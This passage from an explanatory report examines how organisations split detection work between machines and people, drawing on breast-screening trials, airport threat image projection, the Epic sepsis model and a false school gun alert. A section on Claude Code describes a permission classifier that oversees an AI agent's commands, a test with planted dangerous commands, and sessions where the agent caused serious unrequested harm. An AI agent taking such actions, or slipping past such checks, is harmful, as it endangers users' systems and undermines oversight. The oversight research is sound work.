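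Filtering first removes nearly all the false alarms and most of the work, but the person can't recover the 10 targets that the machine dropped, and misses 9 more. Judging first reduces misses, because an alert can only prompt a second look at something the person has already cleared, but it saves no time. Independent judgement reduces both errors and takes the most work. Deferral saves nearly three quarters of the work, and its effect on each error depends on where the designer sets its two thresholds. Correlated errors would usually reduce the gains in the last three rows.

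### Deferral as a calculation

A deferral rule compares, for each case, the expected cost of the machine's decision with that of the person's. Write p for the probability of a target given the machine's evidence, and M and A for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, as before. If the machine decides, it can stay silent, at an expected cost of pM, or issue an alert, at an expected cost of (1 − p)A. If a person decides, the expected cost is

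C + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × A

where C is the cost of the person's time, m is the share of targets the person misses, and f is the share of harmless cases the person flags. The case should go to whichever option is cheapest.

The table uses the person from the first example, so m is 10% and f is 5%. A false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100 and a review costs 0.1.

| Probability of a target | Machine stays silent | Machine issues an alert | Person decides | Cheapest |
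|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 | Silence |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.35 | Person |
| 20% | 20.00 | 0.80 | 2.14 | Alert |

With these costs, the machine should clear cases below about 0.17%, issue an alert without review above about 8%, and send everything in between to a person. The most suspicious cases skip review because a person reviewing cases like the 20% one would miss a tenth of the targets, and those misses would cost more than the false alarms the person prevented.

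The calculation must use the person's error rates on similar cases. If a reviewer missed more than about 42% of the targets in cases rated at 2%, an automatic alert would have a lower expected loss than a review. Sending people every case that the machine can't classify confidently can therefore be a mistake, for instance when an image is too blurred for either to read.

If staff don't have time for every case that the rule defers, they should rank the cases by how much a review saves compared with the machine's best decision, and work down the list until time runs out. A review saves 0.63 at a probability of 2% and 0.30 at 0.5%, so the 2% case goes first. If there is time only for reviews that save at least 0.5, people should see cases between 0.7% and 3.2%, and the machine should decide the rest. When some reviews take longer than others, the ranking should use the saving per minute. Cases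 usually arrive one at a time, so a team would set a minimum saving in advance and raise it as the queue grew. As in the earlier example with time for only 500 alerts, the saving on the last case reviewed shows what another reviewer would be worth.

### How the methods developed

Engineers had long built classifiers that gave no answer when their confidence was low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel pointed out in 2018 that this ignores who will answer instead. Their method, learning to defer, trained the classifier to account for the person's errors and biases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "ask the person" as one more answer the classifier could give, so that a program sorting images into ten classes would have an eleventh output. Their training method leads to the best division of cases between classifier and person, given enough examples of the person's decisions.

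Google's CoDoC system (2023) used an existing detector's scores and clinicians' past decisions to learn at which scores the clinician was more likely to be right. It did not change the detector itself. On old British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual process of two readers and arbitration, with no more misses and 66% less work for clinicians. Alves and colleagues (2024) added unequal weights for misses and false alarms and a limit on each person's caseload, and tested their method on fraud detection with simulated analysts.

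Tests on past decisions may be inaccurate because people might judge a case differently when it is deferred to them than they did in the ordinary flow. Deferral changes how often they see a target. In the first example, targets make up 2% of deferred cases but only 1% of all cases, and people search differently when targets are more common.

Most methods also assume that a reviewer can do the same amount of work at any hour. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the reviewer's workload limit as conditions change. Its example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while helping to track other vessels. The system would estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres.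 Depending on the load and the risk, it would log an alert, have the technician check one step of the AI's reasoning or all of it, or send the case ashore.

The danger is that the display would withhold alerts when an intrusion could do the most harm. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate exposure to attack separately, and lower the threshold for showing an alert when exposure is greater. They have not tested whether their estimate of load predicts how well people review alerts.

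### The Swedish trial

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on dividing cases between machines and people. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the clinic recalls the woman for more tests if suspicion remains after discussion. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most of this work is reading healthy images.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. The AI rated each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. Radiologists could see the rating, and the software marked suspicious areas in the highest-rated images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity,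 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
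| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers from 44% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms hardly changed. The increase in detection is too large to attribute to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

The result for interval cancers is weaker. The trial showed, as the researchers intended, that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. It did not establish that AI reduces them, because the confidence interval for the observed 12% fall runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, but the researchers present this only as a description.

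The higher hit rate also needs careful interpretation, because it counts only diagnosed cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 11 fewer with AI, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 65 more known ones. Some of these were probably slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Chance may account for a few.

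The trial tested ratings, marks and single reading together, so it can't show which of them helped. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, no other randomised trial had shown higher detection by 2025. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reports that a large British trial will test whether an AI tool helps radiologists find breast cancer.

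### The German safety net

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested a design in which the radiologist judges first. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software labelled 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' work list, classified 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unclassified.

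Radiologists first read the highly suspicious images without any mark or warning. An alert called the safety net appeared only if they found nothing. It showed them the suspicious area, which they had to accept or reject. This keeps the machine's marks from steering the initial search and spares radiologists alerts that could not change their decision.

Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for the safety net, and its alert appeared in 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the group. So at least 9% of the alerts shown were true, about 14 times the cancer rate in the whole group. The real figure may be higher, because Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected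 had cancer. They write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those working without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those would never have spread. The study has not yet reported interval cancers.

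These comparisons depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to get through the "normal" examinations quickly, then switched to their usual software for the others. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers compared examinations with similar chances of being read with AI, and several checks supported their method, but this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the study. The study did not compare showing the alert after the radiologist's judgement with showing it before, so it can't establish how much the order contributed.

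The effect on workload is also uncertain, because nobody timed the readings without AI. With AI, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination labelled "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if the machine had cleared the "normal" examinations without a radiologist, the amount of reading would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

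Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the machine labelled "normal", but they also recalled 1,885 women from this group who had no cancer. Clearing all these examinations automatically would have meant about one more missed cancer for every 94 false recalls avoided and every 7,700 examinations that nobody had to read. A screening programme has to decide whether to accept that trade-off. The true ratio may differ, because these counts leave out cancers that both the machine and the radiologists missed.

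### Other ways of dividing mammograms

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot let the machine clear low-risk examinations alone and had two radiologists read the others with AI support. The team applied this arrangement and ordinary double reading in parallel to 31,301 women, according to France's Institut national du cancer. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Clearing low-risk examinations first should by itself reduce false alarms, so the AI support on the remaining cases probably led radiologists to recall more women.

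In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI and the radiologists judged examinations independently. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Eisemann and colleagues report that recalls fell by 4%. ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged it normal.

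When either reader can send a case to a meeting, the people at the meeting prevent many of the false alarms. A programme that replaces one reader with a machine therefore still needs people with the time and authority to reject the machine's suggestions.

Any of these arrangements can fail if the machine's scores shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 old British mammograms. Using it as the second reader would have cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers then ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, its scores were distributed differently, so they had to recalibrate the threshold. A system that clears cases by itself could clear too many if its threshold is outdated.

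### Approving an AI agent's commands

Asking a person to approve cases one at a time can fail badly when nearly all of them are harmless. Claude Code, the programming agent whose two-stage permission classifier was described earlier, used to ask users before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. The classifier now decides first, and the user steps in mainly when the agent cannot find an acceptable way to continue.

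To compare human reviewers with a classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the study replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

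| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. The testers therefore added very little as a second check on every command, and they did worst on the commands that the classifier allowed, which were the only ones where a second check could help.

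The study has important limits. The product's maker commissioned it, and the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. People protecting their own files might read requests more carefully. Testers may have grown used to approving, but tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, so different thresholds could explain part of the gap, though they are unlikely to explain all of it. If testers rejected 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which real users reject all requests, their d′ would be only about 0.8.

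Data from real use also favor the classifier over manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different work. An independent test found that the classifier missed dangerous actions more often when the user's request was ambiguous.

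People may be more useful when they judge fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users do read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems an organisation depends on. By the cost rule above, that makes sense if the reviewer has time to look properly, because a careful review is worth more when a miss would do more harm.

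### Where should an operator look?

Dividing cases is harder when they arrive as continuous signals. A plant operator or pilot watches several displays, and a detector may cover only some of them. In the 1960s, John Senders modelled how often an observer needs to look at each display. He used a theorem from communications engineering, which implies that an observer can follow a fluctuating signal only by sampling it at least twice in each of its fastest cycles. A needle that can swing up and back in 10 seconds needs a look every 5 seconds, and one that takes a minute needs a look every 30 seconds. If each look takes a second, the two needles together occupy 14 seconds of every minute. In Senders' experiments, practised observers looked more often at faster dials, but tended to look too seldom at the fastest and too often at the slowest.

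Senders' model leaves out how much harm a delay does and how much of the watching a detector already does. Suppose an operator looks at a display n times an hour. A fault that no alarm announces will then wait, on average, for half the gap between looks, or 1/(2n) hours. If there are r such faults an hour and each hour of delay costs d, the expected loss is rd/(2n). An additional look reduces this by about rd/(2n²), and the operator does best when an additional look is worth the same at every display. If all looks take equally long, this means that

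n is proportional to √(r × d)

For example, pump A has four unannounced faults an hour and pump B has one. Delays are equally harmful at both, and the operator has time for 90 checks an hour.

| Looks per hour at A | Looks per hour at B | Total delay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 3.3 minutes |
| 60 | 30 | 3.0 minutes |
| 72 | 18 | 3.3 minutes |
| 90 | 0 | The operator never finds B's faults |

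A has four times as many faults as B but needs only twice as many looks. If a new alarm announced three out of every four faults in A, the operator should divide the looks equally between A and B, which would give B 15 more an hour. Better detection of one problem should therefore help people find others, if they shift their attention.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should judge operators by where they look as well as by the faults they miss. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey followed this advice in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (2014), recording the eye movements of 65 students in a simulated cockpit. The students kept a cursor centred, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges, which showed 16 faults in each of three 10-minute blocks. One group had no alarm. The other groups had alarms that never sounded falsely but missed 5, 4, 2 or 1 of every 16 faults.

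| Faults the alarm missed | Missed faults that students caught | Faults caught by student and alarm together |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73% |
| 5 of 16 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 of 16 | 71% | 92% |
| 2 of 16 | 58% | 93% |
| 1 of 16 | 51% | 96% |

The middle column comes from *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier paper on the same experiment. Better alarms appear to cause the decline, but it could be due to chance. In the last row, 13 students each faced three faults that the alarm missed, so the 51% is only 20 faults out of 39.

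Students with either of the two best alarms spent little of their looking time on the gauges throughout. Those with the worst alarm watched the gauges more and more, eventually about as much as students who had no alarm. The increase came entirely while the alarm was silent, as one would expect if misses reduce reliance without affecting compliance. These students also got worse at controlling the cursor, while every other group improved.

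The results support the earlier 70% rule only weakly, though Onnasch and colleagues count them as some support for it. In the last block, students with the worst alarm controlled the cursor about as well as everyone else. Over the whole experiment, they and their alarm caught far more faults than students without one, although the alarm did not free their eyes for other work.

Whether the students watched the gauges too much depends on how much it mattered to notice a fault quickly. By the square-root rule, an alarm that misses 5 of 16 faults should cut the number of looks to 56% of what it would be without an alarm, and one that misses 1 of 16 should cut it to 25%. But each fault in this experiment disappeared after 10 seconds, and a student who noticed it in the ninth second did as well as one who noticed it in the first. Looking every 10 seconds would have caught every fault, and looking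 half as often would have caught about half. Each look, up to one every 10 seconds, was therefore worth as much as the last, so a student had reason either to look every 10 seconds or to ignore the silent gauges. Students who decided that the 5 faults the alarm missed in 10 minutes were worth catching were right to watch the gauges as closely as if they had no alarm.

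## How can an organisation find out what its system misses, and who answers for the errors?

Staff discover a false alarm as soon as they check the alert. A miss usually stays hidden unless it does visible harm, because nobody checks the cases that the detector clears. In the hypothetical cargo example from Cazares, staff examine the 590 items that the scanner flags and load the other 9,510 straight onto the plane, including 10 that contain explosives. They discover all 500 false alarms and none of the misses. To learn its miss rate, an organisation has to look for misses, which takes more work the rarer they are.

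### Verification bias

Verification bias is the distortion that arises when the chance that staff check a case depends on the detector's output. Suppose staff in the running example check every alert and 1 in 100 of the cleared cases. At a 90% hit rate, the detector clears about 95,600 cases, 10 of which contain targets. Staff check about 956 of these cases and will probably find no targets. In their records, the detector seems to catch nearly 100% of targets. Its false-alarm rate seems to be 82% instead of 4.3%, because the records include all the false alarms but few of the harmless cases it cleared. Only the PPV is correct, because staff checked every alert.

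Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. If staff checked a random 1 in 100 of the cleared cases, each checked case should count 100 times. The correction fails if staff chose cases that already looked suspicious for some other reason, and it can't help when the sample contains no misses. Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous agent actions, described earlier, probably has the same bias.

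### How large must an audit be?

If a share q of the cleared cases contain a target, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the audit size for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which is roughly

n = 3/q

| Detector's hit rate | Cleared cases per miss | Audit size for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 9,560 | 28,650 |
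| 99% | 75,000 | 224,000 |

At ten seconds a case, the audit in the middle row takes 80 hours. This assumes the auditor recognises every target. An auditor who recognises only half would need to check twice as many cases.

A small audit can make a detector look better than it is. If staff check 1,000 cleared cases and find no targets, as many as 3 in every 1,000 cleared cases could still be targets. Across 95,600 cleared cases, that would be about 287 misses. A detector that caught 90 targets and missed 287 would have a hit rate of 24%.

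Finding one miss doesn't establish the hit rate either. Even if an organisation audited 95,600 cleared cases from a continuing stream and found 10 misses, the hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

### Cheaper ways to find misses

Most missed targets fall just short of the threshold, so auditors can save work by checking cases there. Under the normal model, about 11,600 cleared cases in the running example lie within 0.72 standard deviations of the threshold, and they include nearly 8 of the 10 misses. An audit of that band needs about 4,500 cases for a 95% chance of finding a miss. But this audit can't find a new kind of target that gives the detector no evidence, which may be the most dangerous kind. A sensible audit therefore samples heavily near the threshold and lightly everywhere else, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

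Planted test cases measure the hit rate more directly. With 300 planted targets, an organisation can estimate a hit rate of 90% to within about 3.4 percentage points. The estimate applies only to targets like the planted ones.

Organisations discover some misses through later events. Breast-screening programmes learn of some from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings, and banks learn of missed fraud when customers complain. This evidence comes late and is incomplete because some misses never surface. Outcome records can also make good alerts look false. If a nurse answers an alert and prevents a collapse, the record shows an alert with no collapse after it.

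A second detector can reveal misses by the first if staff check the alerts from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and the same formula works here:

estimated targets = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If A finds 90 targets, B finds 80 and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two detectors have found 98 between them, so about 2 remain. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If both detectors tended to miss the same targets, the overlap might be 78. The estimate would then be 92, the same as the number found, and the organisation would conclude that nothing was left when 8 of the 100 targets remained.

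### Threat image projection

Airports plant test cases during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message identifies it as fictitious, and the screener checks the real image before releasing the bag. If the screener clears the bag, a message reports the miss. The airport can then estimate how many such threats its screeners catch, and the screeners get feedback that they would almost never get from real misses.

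*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling a large amount of data before judging any screener, and drawing the test images from a large library of realistic threats. A screener who catches 40 of 50 fictitious items in a month has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a monthly ranking would mostly reflect luck. The results may also be of little use for assessing the detection software, because the test bypasses the software if it analyses the bag before the fictitious item appears.

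Planting threats also changes the behaviour that the airport wants to measure, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Human Factors in Security*, by Speed, Woo and colleagues, reports a preliminary experiment in which 13 student interns each searched 1,000 displays for a perfect letter T among misshapen ones. Only the last display contained a perfect T, and only one of the 13 found it. Fictitious threats make targets more common, so they probably make screeners more likely to report a real one, but also to raise more false alarms. The measured hit rate then holds only while the airport keeps planting threats at the same rate.

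Screeners may also come to expect any gun on the screen to be fictitious, because nearly every gun they have seen was. The tests also hold up the queue each time a screener correctly reports a fictitious item. If 1 bag in 50 carries one, a screener who views 150 bags an hour has three extra threats to deal with in that hour.

The method does not test what happens after the screener's decision, because the item exists only on the screen and no one has to search a bag for it. Speed and colleagues note that evaluations of physical security often stop even earlier, at the console that displays the alarm. Covert tests with real objects cover more of the process. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

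### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital takes a risk if it relies on a developer's tests of a detector instead of running its own. The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is an example. The model used hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.0 to 1.35.

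*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, a d′ of about 0.5. The model flagged 18% of the stays but caught only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and its PPV was 12%. Of the flagged sepsis patients, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors could have learned something new from the alerts in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

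Much of the gap seems to come from what counts as a correct prediction. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the area rose to 0.80, inside Epic's range. But an alert after sepsis begins is far less useful than an early one. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later found that the model did about as well as chance before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Ordering one is a sign that doctors already suspect infection, so the model's better scores partly reflected what they were already doing.

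According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The 2021 figures describe the old version. A hospital still can't assume that the new one works on its wards. Before using it, the hospital can run the model on current patients without showing staff the scores, then compare those scores with what happens to the patients.

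### What to record

A successful trial describes the detector only as it was at the time. Afterwards, an organisation can watch for changes with a few routine measures:

| Measure | How to record it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | True alerts as a share of checked alerts, for each type and site | Rarer targets, a worse detector or a different threshold |
| Alerts per person per hour | The busiest hours as well as the average | Staff no longer have time to check |
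| Response time | From the alert to the first look at the evidence, with true alerts counted separately | Fatigue, understaffing or alerts that reach the wrong person |
| Overrides | How often people reject the output, and how often they prove right | People have stopped checking, or know something the detector does not |
| Drift | The spread of scores for all cases, cleared ones included | A change in the sensor, the software or the cases |

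Someone who watches only the alerts can mistake a failing detector for an improving one. Suppose a worn sensor lowers every score in the running example by a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of alerts drops from 4,370 to about 2,540 and the PPV rises from 2.1% to 3.4%. Operators will welcome both changes, but misses rise from 10 to 15. The scores of the cleared cases would show the shift within days, long before an audit found the extra misses.

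Record-keeping can interfere with the response to an alarm. At a site that Speed and colleagues studied, operators had to acknowledge every alarm and enter its cause through a series of menus. When several alarms came in quick succession, the menus overwhelmed even the interface's developer. Software can store the times and scores automatically, and operators can enter the causes after the rush.

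### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

These measures can still miss an error that arises after the alert, as it passes from one person to the next. On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Maryland and handcuffed a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of Doritos. A program called Omnilert, which searches school camera footage for guns, had flagged him. Staff had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

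| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

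The review worked as planned and took about two minutes. The trouble came from a copy of the alert that went to 15 people, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The district sent such messages to principals only for their awareness, but this one contained the same alarming picture the reviewers saw. The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

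As people passed the alert on, a request to check an image also became a report of a person with a weapon, which is what the officers received. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another of the inspector general's findings, that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. Cancelling the alert in the software could not recall the officers.

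The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with an app that shows everyone alerts in the same format, and training staff twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but produced no attendance logs to prove it. A simpler safeguard would be to attach the cancellation to the alert, so that anyone who opened the link at 7:17 would see "cancelled" across the picture.

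False alarms were routine in this system. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the software's detections, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 detections, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 required that call. Some of the others showed replica guns or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

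None of these counts includes the guns that the software missed, which the public has learned about mainly after shootings. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the gunman's pistol. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

In November 2026, Allen and three other teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and school and police officials. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, their lawyer argues that the principal overrode the alert's cancellation and that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Omnilert apologised to the students but replied that the district's staff had cancelled the alert promptly and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The inspector general found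 no racial bias in the software, but that finding does not cover the people who acted on the alert. The students' lawyer doubts that they would have treated white teenagers the same way.

### How much does the person contribute?

Organisations often answer worries about such errors by promising that a person makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish the duties that an organisation assigns to someone, called role responsibility, from how much that person actually affects the outcome, called causal responsibility. To measure the latter, they use entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Write X for the person's decision and Y for the detector's output:

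responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the detector's output. Someone who always follows the detector scores 0, and someone whose decisions are unrelated to its output scores 1.

The person in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.5. If they make the best possible use of a detector with a d′ of 2.0, they will go against it in about 8% of cases, and their responsibility is 0.41. This assumes that the person's errors are independent of the detector's, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that half the cases contain targets. Their responsibility falls to 0.12 if the detector's d′ is 3, and to 0.02 if it is 4. The person still has the final say in every case but hardly ever has good reason to overrule the detector. Douer and Meyer therefore call broad human-in-the-loop policies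 misleading.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure in two laboratory experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better machine, who relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

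A high score can come from useful judgement or from noise. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would score 1, so a manager should also check how often the reviewer's overrides prove right.

The measure is also an average over many cases, so it can't assign responsibility for a single event like the one at Kenwood. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that can. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. Police would probably not have come to Kenwood if the company's reviewer had not forwarded the image, or if the principal had not reported it, or if the school's officer had not called the precinct. N is 0 for all three, so each has a responsibility of 1. The measure shows who could have prevented the harm but not who should answer for it, which also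 depends on what each person knew and what their job required.

The person who made the last decision is easy to blame. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears moral and legal responsibility for a system they could not really control. The principal had more control than that, since nobody had asked her to act. But the organisation chose who would receive the alert and how they would learn of its cancellation, and only the organisation could change those arrangements for every school.

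### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law puts part of the duty on those who build and use the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

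These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law.

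Knowing about automation bias protects people only weakly against misses, as Skitka's training experiment showed. A provider could give stronger evidence that oversight works by planting errors and reporting how many the overseers caught, but Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article specifically forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. It makes some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs, who watched the same displays together, made about as many errors as people working alone.
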